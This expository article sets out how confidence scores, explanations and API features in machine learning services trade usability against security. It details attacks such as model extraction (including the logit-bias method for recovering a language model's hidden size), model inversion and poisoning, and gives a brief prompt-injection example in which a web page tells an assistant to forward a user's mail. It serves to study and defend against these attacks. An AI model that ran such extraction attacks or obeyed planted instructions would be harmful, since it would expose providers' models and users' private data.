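# Trade-offs between usability, interpretability and security in machine learning systems

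## Three design aims and the attacks that set them against each other

Machine learning systems are computer programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use them to judge loan applications, mail providers use them to catch spam, and many people now ask them questions in ordinary language. Designers of these systems generally want them to be easy to use, easy to understand and hard to attack. These aims often support each other, but even in ordinary design decisions, a feature that serves one aim can damage another.

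One such decision is whether a prediction service should report how confident it is. A service that labels customers' photographs, for example, could return only a label, such as "cat", or add a confidence score, such as 93 per cent. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, includes this decision in a list of 78 security risks and identifies harm in both options. If the service returns scores, an attacker who wants a picture mislabelled can change it slightly, send it again and keep the change if the score falls. But a service that returns no scores is "much harder to use correctly". A clinic that receives only a diagnosis cannot tell whether it is nearly certain or little better than a guess.

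McGraw and colleagues advise against sending low-confidence results to untrusted users, though they concede that this gets in the way of normal engineering practice. But honest customers most need a warning when a result is low-confidence. Attackers want the same confidence scores for different reasons, and a service cannot withhold the scores only from attackers without identifying who is asking.

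### Usability, interpretability, transparency and security

Usability is how easily people can do their legitimate work with a system, including how rarely it interrupts, refuses or delays them. A spam filter that blocks one in fifty wanted emails has a usability problem, even if its interface is well designed. A false positive is a mistake of this kind, in which a defence wrongly blocks a legitimate request or input.

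Security is how well a system keeps its protected properties when someone is trying to break them. A model can be right about 99 per cent of ordinary inputs and still be wrong about nearly all the inputs an attacker picks. *SoK*, a 2018 survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, starts from the three traditional properties of computer security. Confidentiality covers the model and its data, integrity means that an adversary cannot steer the outputs, and availability means that legitimate users can get meaningful outputs. The survey adds privacy as a fourth.

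Calling a system secure means little without a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a model used to detect intrusions in network traffic. An insider may have the model itself, while an eavesdropper sees only the traffic, so a defence that works against the eavesdropper may fail against the insider.

Interpretability is how far a person can understand why a model gives an output, and there are two ways to get it. One is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a points table that adds three points for a steady job and subtracts two for a missed payment. The table is its own explanation, and anyone who has it can redo the sum. A neural network with millions of internal numbers is opaque by comparison, so engineers run a separate procedure after the network has produced its output to get a post-hoc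 explanation. This might be a list of the inputs that mattered most, or a counterfactual explanation, which is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes another kind, which finds the training examples whose representations inside the network are most similar to that of the case at hand. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about how the model reached its output, a risk the points table avoids because it is the model itself.

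Transparency is how much the owner of a model discloses about it or its rules, and to whom. The owner can choose to tell a regulator, an applicant and the general public different amounts. Transparency is distinct from interpretability, since a bank can keep a readable points table secret, and a company can publish every internal number of a neural network without helping readers understand any particular answer. People often confuse the two. Papernot and colleagues use "transparency" for explanations of particular outputs, and McGraw and colleagues use it in much the same way.

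McGraw and colleagues hold that opaque systems are much easier to attack because it is harder to notice when something is going wrong. This is consistent with their worry about confidence scores, which help attackers rather than defenders understand the system. Interpretability helps security as long as only the defenders gain that understanding, but many explanations are available to anyone who asks.

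### How a model learns and answers, with a small example

Most models are functions that take an input and return a prediction. The input is a list of numbers, the features. What the function does with them depends on its parameters, which are further numbers that nobody sets by hand. During training, a learning algorithm goes through examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters so as to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and those answers. Engineers then test the model on examples that they held back. At inference, the stage at which people actually use the model, the parameters stay fixed and the model computes predictions for inputs it has not met before. (Some systems go on learning while in use. McGraw and colleagues regard these as riskier, because the attacker has more time to push them off course.)

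Outsiders seldom see the parameters of a commercial model, but they have query access, which means they can send inputs and read the outputs. An attack that uses only this access is a black-box attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker also knows something about the inside of the model, such as its parameters, structure or training data. Papernot and colleagues point out that even the pairs of inputs and outputs available to a black-box attacker carry a good deal of information about the model.

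A model small enough to work out on paper makes this easier to follow. Consider a lender who looks at two features of each applicant, income (x1) and savings (x2), both rescaled so that most applicants fall between 0 and 1. The lending model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a number p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), with w = (1, 2) and b = −1

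Here w·x is short for 1·x1 + 2·x2, and p is the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves the loan when p is at least 0.5. Since e^0 = 1, p equals 0.5 exactly when w·x + b is zero, and it rises as that total rises. So the lender approves anyone for whom x1 + 2·x2 is at least 1. On a chart of income against savings, the line x1 + 2·x2 = 1 is the decision boundary, with refusals below it and approvals on or above it.

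An applicant with an income of 0.4 and savings of 0.2 scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which gives p ≈ 0.45, and the lender refuses. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.4 scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which gives p ≈ 0.57, and the lender approves. One counterfactual explanation for the first applicant is that the lender would have approved the application if savings had been 0.3 instead of 0.2. Another is that an income of 0.6 would have been enough.

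The lending model itself is easy to read because it has only three parameters, which show that savings count twice as much as income. The lender decides how transparent to be, and could publish the weights, tell each applicant their p, or tell them only yes or no. Real credit models have many more features and much less tidy weights.

### The main attacks

The natural attacker here is an applicant. McGraw and colleagues point out that the person who manipulates an input may well be someone the model is used to assess, and their first example is a loan seeker.

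*Poisoning* happens before or during training. The attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns something false. For example, invented loan records in which people with no savings all repaid in full could reduce the weight the lending model gives to savings. McGraw and colleagues tell engineers to ask what fraction of their training data an attacker could control, and to what extent.

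An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose, sometimes very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Examples collected by McGraw and colleagues include a stop sign that a model mistakes for a speed limit sign and a spam message that gets past a filter. In the lending model, an applicant with savings of 0.2 could cross the boundary by borrowing money from a cousin for one afternoon to show savings of 0.3, but would be no more likely to repay.

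*Model extraction* is copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The obvious harm is theft, since training a good model costs money. An attacker can also use the copy to search for adversarial examples at leisure, without the owner seeing. Papernot reports that inputs which fool the copy are likely to fool the original too, because different models tend to make many of the same errors.

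*Membership inference* is deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a clinic has trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

*Model inversion* goes further and recovers the data themselves. McGraw and colleagues note that people use the term both for extracting details of the training data from a model and for working back from a public output to the secret input behind it. Researchers have inferred features of medical records from the drug dose a model recommended, and have produced a recognisable face from a person's identity and a confidence score. The lending model is a very simple case, since someone who knows its parameters and an applicant's income and p can solve for the applicant's savings.

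*Prompt injection* is text in a document or web page that a language model follows as if its user had written it. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page containing a stranger's instruction to forward the user's mail, an assistant with access to the mailbox may forward it. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's page as one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably marks which part has authority. McGraw and colleagues did not list this attack in January 2020, but they did warn about the older flaw behind it, the mixing of data with commands.

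Several of these attacks don't require breaking in. In model extraction and membership inference, the attacker can send the same kind of queries as any paying customer and learn from the answers. McGraw and colleagues observe that a company can protect its training data with passwords and still leak it, because the trained model retains part of the data.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's ten principles

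Computer security, by contrast, developed around the question of who could get at what. The standard statement of its design principles is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. (McGraw and colleagues date it to 1972.) Saltzer and Schroeder used "security" for the mechanisms and techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. Part of the list is older. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had published five principles in 1974, which he drew from his work on Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once.

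Saltzer and Schroeder did not think that they had a method for building secure systems. Nobody knew how to keep flaws out of a large general-purpose system, they wrote, and every exercise in breaking into such systems had succeeded. The principles were what experience had to offer in the meantime. In their original sense they are:

1. Economy of mechanism: keep the design as small and simple as possible, because normal use does not bring to light the errors that open a way in, and only close inspection will.
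2. Fail-safe defaults: deny access unless someone has given permission, instead of allowing it unless someone has forbidden it.
3. Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
4. Open design: do not let protection depend on keeping the design secret; let it depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard.
5. Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys in different hands, as with a safe-deposit box at a bank.
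6. Least privilege: give each program and each user only the access that the task needs.
7. Least common mechanism: keep to a minimum the machinery that users share and on which all of them depend.
8. Psychological acceptability: make the interface easy to use, so that people apply the protection correctly as a matter of routine.
9. Work factor: compare the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker.
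10. Compromise recording: keep a reliable record that a breach has happened, which can sometimes take the place of more elaborate measures to prevent it.

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the first eight as their design principles and doubted how well work factor and compromise recording suited computers. In a footnote on open design, they acknowledge that people used to military security would rather keep the design secret as well, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and raises the risk of getting caught. The list has nevertheless remained in use. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, taught a computer security course from a scan of the original page, and Papernot and then McGraw and colleagues applied the principles, or an adapted version of them, to machine learning.

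The reasoning behind fail-safe defaults relies on a usability cost. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer a mechanism that fails by refusing access because someone will quickly notice the refusal, whereas a mechanism that fails by allowing access may go wrong for years without anyone knowing. The person who notices is a legitimate user who has been wrongly refused. The principle works partly because these false positives annoy users enough that they report them, and it works less well when users tolerate the refusal or find a way around it.

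### Why usability belonged to security from the start

Psychological acceptability is the only entry on the list that is about people's habits. Saltzer and Schroeder call ease of use essential because protection works only if users apply it correctly, "routinely and automatically". On this view, a mechanism that people cannot use properly has failed as a security mechanism, just as a door that sticks so badly that everyone props it open is insecure however good its lock is.

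The classic demonstration is *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999), which tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting email. Whitten and Tygar chose PGP because its graphical interface was good by the standards of consumer software and its makers advertised it as suitable for novices. PGP gives each person a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message to its owner, and only the owner's private key can unscramble it. The private key also produces digital signatures, which recipients check with the public key.

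The twelve participants were all experienced with email, but none could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography beforehand. Each played a political campaign volunteer who had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted message. They had 90 minutes, the manuals, and email contact with the colleagues, who were played by the experimenter. Only a third succeeded. Three participants sent the secret unencrypted, one of whom appeared to believe that the program had encrypted it for him. Eleven worked out how to encrypt something, but seven of them used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the messages. One participant misunderstood how the keys work and generated a new pair for each colleague.

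The protection in this experiment failed because people could not use the software correctly, not because anyone attacked the cipher, and their mistakes included exposing information that PGP exists to protect. Whitten and Tygar call security software usable if its users know which security tasks they have to perform, can figure out how to perform them, do not make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it. They also explain why good general design was not enough. Security is usually a secondary goal, since people sit down to send email, not to manage keys, and they will give up on protection that is too difficult or annoying. Mistakes can also be irreversible, because once a secret has gone out unprotected, even briefly, there is no way to be sure that nobody has read it.

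Twelve people is a small sample, and the experimenter gave more help to those who asked more questions. Whitten and Tygar reply that they were looking for extreme problems, not comparing participants, and that extra help could hide a problem but not create one. That seems right. The exact proportions deserve little weight, but seven people made the same mistake about keys, which is hard to attribute to chance.

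It is less clear how far the lesson applies. Many of PGP's problems came from bad design that benefited nobody, such as a quill pen icon that gave no hint that signing involves a private key. Fixing it would have made the program easier to use and more secure without helping an attacker. A confidence score is a harder case because the attacker uses the same information that the customer needs.

Even with PGP, though, one of the proposed repairs traded some security for usability. The program showed a rating beside each key for how confident the user could be that it belonged to the person named on it. Whitten and Tygar wanted to remove this rating and several other details from the initial screen so that beginners could concentrate on understanding public and private keys. They expected some security experts to be alarmed, since a user who never sees the rating is easier to trick with a false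 key. They defended the change with what was in effect a threat model, in which most people who encrypt email are worried about eavesdroppers and hardly any about forged keys.

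## Confidence scores returned by prediction services

A confidence score lets customers of a prediction service decide how certain an answer must be before they act on it. A hospital might accept a model's "healthy" reading of a scan only at 0.98 or above and send the rest to a radiologist, while someone sorting holiday photographs might accept 0.6. Scores also help engineers find errors. They can review cases in which the model was wrong but very confident, and may find mislabelled training examples or a kind of input that nobody had planned for. These uses assume that the scores are roughly accurate, meaning that about 90% of answers scored 0.9 are right.

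All of these uses require a confidence score, not just a label. But each score also reveals information about the model, and someone who collects enough scores can work out the model's parameters.

### Three queries to the lending model

Suppose the lender keeps the weights secret but reports p to three decimal places, and anyone can submit invented applications on its website. An attacker submits (0, 0), meaning no income and no savings, then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and receives scores of 0.269, 0.500 and 0.731.

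The attacker can reverse the formula for p by computing ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals the total w·x + b. For the three queries, the totals are −1, 0 and 1. The first query had zeros for both features, so its total is b, and b = −1. The second total is w1 + b = 0, so w1 = 1. The third is w2 + b = 1, so w2 = 2, and the attacker now has the whole model.

A model of this type with d features has d weights and one constant, and each score supplies one linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns. Recovering the model therefore takes at least d + 1 queries, and exactly that many if none of the equations follows from the others. For a model with 50 features, that is 51 queries. The amount of training data makes no difference, so a lender's model trained on ten million loan records takes no more queries to copy than one with the same number of features trained on a thousand.

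Rounding the scores is an obvious defence, but it does not stop the attacker from copying the lender's decisions in this example. If the lender reports one decimal place, the three scores become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the totals become −0.847, 0 and 0.847. The attacker gets b = −0.847 and w = (0.847, 2 × 0.847), so every parameter shrinks by the same factor. The copy's probabilities are therefore slightly too close to 0.5, but its decision boundary is still correct. Dividing 0.847·x1 + 2 × 0.847·x2 = 0.847 by 0.847 gives the lender's boundary, x1 + 2·x2 = 1, so the copy approves and refuses the same people.

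That exactness depends on the three queries in the example. One fell on the boundary, and the totals of the other two were equally far from zero on opposite sides, so the rounding errors matched. If the attacker sends (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), the rounded scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7, which lead to w ≈ (1.35, 1.69). This copy approves an applicant with an income of 0.4 and savings of 0.2, whom the lender refuses. Rounding can therefore make a copy built from three queries inaccurate, but if the attacker sends thirty, the errors will partly cancel.

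### Copying models on commercial services

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on commercial services that rented out models at the time. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML, which ran a marketplace for models, all returned high-precision scores (Amazon gave 16 significant digits). The researchers trained models on public data in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's model, then tried to copy them through the ordinary API, the interface other programs use to send queries.

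Logistic regression models, the type used in the lending example, were as easy to copy as expected from the arithmetic. In tests on the researchers' own machines, copying a model took 41 queries on average and at most 113, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. On Amazon's service, copying a model that recognises handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. Copying a model that predicts people's income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Amazon sorted numeric inputs into bins before passing them to the model, so the researchers first had to find the edges of the bins.

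Copying decision trees needed a different method. A tree applies a series of tests to each input until it reaches an end point, which has its own label and score. In most trees, few end points share a score, so an attacker can use the score to identify the end point. If the attacker changes one feature slightly and the score changes, the tree must test that feature somewhere between the two values. On BigML, 1,150 queries were enough to copy a credit-risk tree exactly. BigML also answered queries with some features missing, which helped customers with incomplete records but also made trees easier to copy. In a simulation of its service, copying a tree built on tax data took about 101,000 queries when every query had to be complete and about 30,000 when incomplete queries were allowed.

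Returning only labels is the natural remedy, but it slows the attack rather than preventing it. In the lending model, an attacker who sees only "approved" or "refused" can set savings to zero and search for the income at which the answer changes, halving the interval each time. If the search starts between 0 and 2, eleven queries locate the change at an income of 1, to within a thousandth. Ten more, with income at zero, locate it at savings of 0.5. The boundary is a straight line, so these two points determine it, and the attacker needs about twenty queries instead of three. The attacker still can't determine the weights, because w = (2, 4) with b = −2 would produce the same decisions.

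Tramèr and colleagues found a similar ratio. For two-class linear models, they needed an average of 827 label-only queries to make a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99 per cent of tested inputs, about twenty times as many queries as with scores. For linear models with several classes, the ratio was about a hundred. Copying small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average, and the researchers were unsure whether copying at that scale would be cheaper than paying for the predictions.

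Withholding scores multiplies the attacker's costs. That may be enough to stop a customer who wants to save a few dollars in fees, but it probably won't stop a fraudster who wants a private copy of a fraud detector to practise on. The models tested were small and mostly of types that the attacker knew or could guess, so the query counts are weak evidence of what it would cost to copy a large modern network.

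### Reconstructing faces from scores

Confidence scores also help attackers with model inversion, the recovery of training data. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) demonstrates an attack on face recognition models, which take a photograph and return a name with a confidence score. To recover the face that goes with a known name, the attack starts from a blank image and repeatedly works out which pixel changes would raise the score for that name and makes them, until the score stops improving.

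The researchers trained three kinds of model on photographs of 40 people and showed the reconstructions to paid online workers. Each worker had to pick the matching person from five photographs or say that the person was not among them. With the simplest model, workers picked the right person up to 87 per cent of the time, compared with a little under 20 per cent for guessing.

In most runs, the attacker had the model itself. With only the scores, the attacker could recover equally good faces from the simplest model in about a minute, but recovering one face from either of the two more complex networks would have taken 50 to 80 days. Tramèr and colleagues later copied the simplest model first and used the copy to recover all 40 faces. This took about 41,000 queries, compared with the roughly 800,000 that the direct method would have taken.

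Rounding works better against this attack than against copying. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. The attack depends on how the score shifts when one pixel changes slightly, and rounding hides such small shifts. They concluded that services could avoid such attacks with negligible loss of usefulness, though they had not tested an attacker who adapts to the rounding.

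That conclusion now looks too optimistic. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed faces without any scores. The method checks which labels the model returns for many variations of an image, then uses them to move the image towards the middle of the region that the model labels as the target person. It outperformed the existing black-box attack it was compared with.

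The harm this does depends on what the labels represent. In face recognition, each label is one person, so a typical image for the label shows that person. The same procedure applied to a model that sorts cats from dogs would presumably produce an image of a generic cat or dog.

### Why the scores of a language model reveal its size

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden size. The last layer, a table of weights with one row per token in the vocabulary, turns this list into a raw score, or logit, for each token. A final formula converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size. In the LLaMA family of open models, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

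A toy model has three tokens and a hidden size of two, and its last layer turns the two hidden numbers, u and v, into the logits u, v and u + v. The third logit is always the sum of the first two, whatever the input. Every possible output therefore lies on one plane in three-dimensional space, because the model has only two numbers to vary. An outsider who has seen the outputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) can build every later output from them. For example, (3, 2, 5) is three times the first plus twice the second. The hidden size is the largest number of independent outputs that an outsider can collect, here two.

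The same count works on real models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) queried Pythia-1.4b, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048. The number of independent outputs stopped growing at 2,048, however many queries they added. The outputs also reveal the last layer, up to a change of coordinates. In the toy model, this means an outsider learns which plane the outputs lie on but not which directions on it correspond to u and v.

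Commercial services withheld the full set of logits and typically returned logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for only the few most likely tokens. But they also offered a setting called logit bias that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a word out of the output. A customer could use it to lift any token into the visible top five, read its score and subtract the boost, then repeat this for the whole vocabulary.

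Carlini and colleagues did this to five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that every hidden size they found was correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
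| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and, for under $1,000, estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's embedding size at about 4,096. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650, but argued that corrupted outputs would push the count up and that designers usually choose powers of two, which suggested 4,096. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the estimate against the true figures, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish.

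One layer is a small part of a large model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing it and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how the shape of the outputs can reveal a bottleneck one layer deeper, which a simple count of dimensions misses, but this is still far from enough to produce a working copy of the model.

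Scores can also leak details of the model's input, which may matter more to users. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, studied models that answer questions about images and found that the top few logits can reveal details of an image that are unrelated to the question. In some cases, these logits revealed as much as a direct projection of the model's full internal state. A service could therefore leak part of an image by showing the scores to someone who was not supposed to see it.

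Finlayson and colleagues saw benefits in the weakness they had found. Each model's outputs lie on a different plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), which customers can use as the model's signature. If the scores change but the plane doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the plane changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. An auditor could also use the plane to catch a company that sells someone else's open model as its own, unless the company had retrained it slightly to avoid detection. The researchers suggested that providers might keep the feature to maintain their customers' trust.

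### What providers changed, and what is available in 2026

OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them privately. The attack is about ten times cheaper for someone who can use logprobs and logit bias together, so one mitigation is to allow either alone but not both together. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a slower version needs only logit bias. Removing logit bias would stop all the known versions, but developers use it to block unwanted words and control the form of the output. Carlini and colleagues proposed replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. Developers could still block words but could no longer raise or lower scores, which the attack relies on.

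Customers of newer models get much less. Microsoft's documentation from the GPT-5 period lists both logprobs and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. For OpenAI's own service, a developer in the 2026 forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." However, a developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get logprobs from these two models with reasoning switched off, although the list came back empty when the request also asked for output in a fixed format. The older gpt-4.1-nano still accepted a request for the 20 most likely tokens, according to a post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. According to a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini did not support logprobs on the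 Google endpoint that imitates OpenAI's interface. This does not establish what Google's own interface offered.

Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy and no evidence of its motive, although other developers can easily check the error messages. One commenter in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* points out that reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first one, o1-preview, which came out some months after the two attacks. OpenAI may have withheld logprobs to protect its last layer, or for other reasons, such as keeping competitors from copying the model through its reasoning text.

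The developer who wanted a fixed format was using logprobs as a cheap measure of confidence in classification labels, which is what scores are for. The person who started the thread on GPT-5 asked whether anyone knew another method. One is to ask the model the same question twenty times and count how often it gives each answer. This costs about twenty times as much, and for an answer that the model gives 90 per cent of the time, the estimate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Attackers can use this method too, so the provider has made the information more expensive for everyone.

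Withholding confidence scores may matter less for users of reasoning models. Once a model has written out its reasoning and reached a conclusion, the probability of the final token is likely to be close to 1 whether or not the conclusion is right. Withholding scores more clearly hinders auditing, since customers cannot use them to check whether the provider has replaced the model.

### What the remedies cost honest users

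Rounding does little harm when the customer's threshold is coarse, but the hospital that accepts readings only at 0.98 or above needs at least two decimals. With one decimal, 0.96 and 0.99 both appear as 1.0, although the first implies four times the risk of error. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on copying models with several classes. At two or three decimals, the attack was weaker but still far better than one that used only labels, so the precision the hospital needs would still help an attacker copy such a model.

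If a service returns only labels, the provider chooses the threshold instead of the customer, and has to use the same value for a hospital as for holiday photographs. Returning only labels makes copying a model more expensive by the factors already described, but it does not stop attackers from reconstructing faces. It also achieves little if the service explains its decisions, since explanations can reveal a model too.

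Query limits work only where an attack needs far more queries than honest use. A hospital could easily send 41 queries in a morning, so no tolerable limit would protect a small logistic regression that can be attacked with that many. Limits are more practical for language models, since finding the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo took up to 40 million queries. Even there, Carlini and colleagues list several difficulties with limiting logit-bias queries for each prompt. The provider would have to record everyone's queries and, because an attacker can open many accounts, pool the records across customers, which creates a privacy risk for all of them. The limit would also have to be unrelated to the hidden size, or it would reveal the size.

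The last remedy is to withhold the answer when confidence is low, which Papernot presents as a fail-safe default for machine learning. Suppose the lender passes an application to a member of staff, instead of answering automatically, when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The applicants who scored 0.45 and 0.57 both wait longer, and the lender pays for the review, though a person may well judge such close cases better than the model.

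Withholding an answer also reveals information. With no savings, automatic refusals end at an income of about 0.595 and automatic approvals begin at about 1.405, with the boundary halfway between, at 1. An attacker who knows that the limits are 0.4 and 0.6 therefore knows p at both incomes, and can solve for the weight on income and the constant just as if the lender had reported scores. A similar search along savings gives the other weight. So in this model, a lender who withholds doubtful answers and announces the limits reveals more than one who always answers yes or no.

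Papernot expects attackers to adapt to whatever threshold the defender picks, but values the mechanism because it makes them do more work. The mechanism also doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. His example is a medical insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. The record of someone whose only condition is short-sightedness fits none of these groups, but the model has to put it in one. Because training treats every example as a certain case of its label, the score for such a record may not be low enough for the insurer to notice.

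## Explanations that reveal the model or its training data

A lender that answers only "approved" or "refused" reveals little with each answer. But refused applicants usually want to know why, and in some countries the law entitles them to a reason. A useful reason must reveal something true about how the model decides, and an attacker can ask for it as easily as an applicant. In the lending model, an attacker who sees only labels needs about twenty queries to find the decision boundary, but one who also sees certain kinds of explanation needs only one.

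### What each kind of explanation contains

A gradient lists how fast the model's output changes as each feature changes slightly. For image models, engineers often display it as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. In the lending model, the total is x1 + 2·x2 − 1. Adding 0.01 to income raises the total by 0.01, and adding 0.01 to savings raises it by 0.02, so the gradient is (1, 2) for every applicant. These numbers are the model's weights, so a single gradient reveals all of them, however many features the model has. A single score is then enough to calculate the constant.

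The lender might instead return the gradient of p, the probability of repayment. This gradient is the original two numbers multiplied by p(1 − p), so an applicant at (0, 0), where p is 0.269, gets (0.197, 0.393). The second number is still twice the first, and anyone who also sees p can divide by p(1 − p) to recover the originals.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction without access to the model's internals. It makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The applicant sees the weights of this simple model, often attached to ranges such as "savings below 0.3". For the lending model, LIME's weights would also be in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2. For a more complicated model, the weights describe only the model's behaviour for similar applicants, and sometimes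 describe it inaccurately.

SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, and assigns each feature a share of it. The shares are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, in which each feature gets its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. If the score is linear and the features are treated as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average for that feature. Suppose average income and average savings are both 0.5. The refused applicant, with an income of 0.4 and savings of 0.2, then gets −0.1 for income and −0.6 for savings, and learns that low savings were the main problem. An attacker who submits (0, 0) and then (1, 1) sees the SHAP values rise by 1 for income and 2 for savings, which again are the weights, and two queries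 would also be enough for fifty features.

A counterfactual explanation gives the attacker a point at or near the decision boundary. For an applicant at (0, 0), the nearest approved point by straight-line distance is (0.2, 0.4), which is on the boundary because 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so the boundary must be the one line through (0.2, 0.4) at a right angle to the path from (0, 0), which is x1 + 2·x2 = 1. The attacker can then predict every decision, but not every score, because the scale of the weights is unknown.

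This result depends on what "nearest" means. Many applicants would rather change one thing than two, so a lender could choose the counterfactual with the smallest sum of changes. The applicant at (0, 0) would then be told that savings of 0.5 would have been enough, which reveals one point on the boundary but not its slope. But applicants also like to have a choice. If the lender tells the refused applicant at (0.4, 0.2) that either savings of 0.3 or an income of 0.6 would have been enough, the letter reveals two points on the boundary, (0.4, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2), which are enough to work out the lender's whole rule.

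### Copying larger models

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the argument about gradients to neural networks with one hidden layer. Each of the layer's h units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. The attacker uses binary search along a straight line through the input space to find points where the gradient changes. If only one unit switches at such a point, the difference between the gradients on either side is that unit's weights, scaled by its influence on the output and possibly with the signs reversed. After finding all h units, the attacker determines the signs with a few more queries.

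The attack needs a number of queries proportional to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, however many inputs the network has. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. A query that returns the output and its gradient supplies 785 numbers, so an attacker needs at least about 100 such queries. A query that returns only the output supplies one number. The proof assumes that no hidden unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

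*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attack studies. In experiments it summarises on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, a copy of a small image network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for labels. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of about ten, with a lower target accuracy. Part of the reduction arises because each gradient contains 784 numbers, one for each pixel in the image. Even so, limits or charges per query protect a model less when the service returns gradients.

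Counterfactuals are more useful to a loan applicant than raw gradients. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used them to copy neural networks trained on three public datasets. One was the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and was used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker sends invented or collected records, receives a label and a counterfactual for each, and trains a copy on the labelled records and the counterfactuals. Each query therefore gives the attacker two examples on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary.

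After 1,000 queries, the copy's agreement with the original depended on what the attacker knew about the training data:

| What the attacker knew about the Adult data | Agreement after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Realistic records from the same source | 94–95% |
| How each feature is distributed, but not how features go together | about 93% |
| Only the possible values of each feature | 84–86% |

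Knowing the structure of the network made little difference. Returning several counterfactuals per query improved the copies, as one would expect from the letter with two options.

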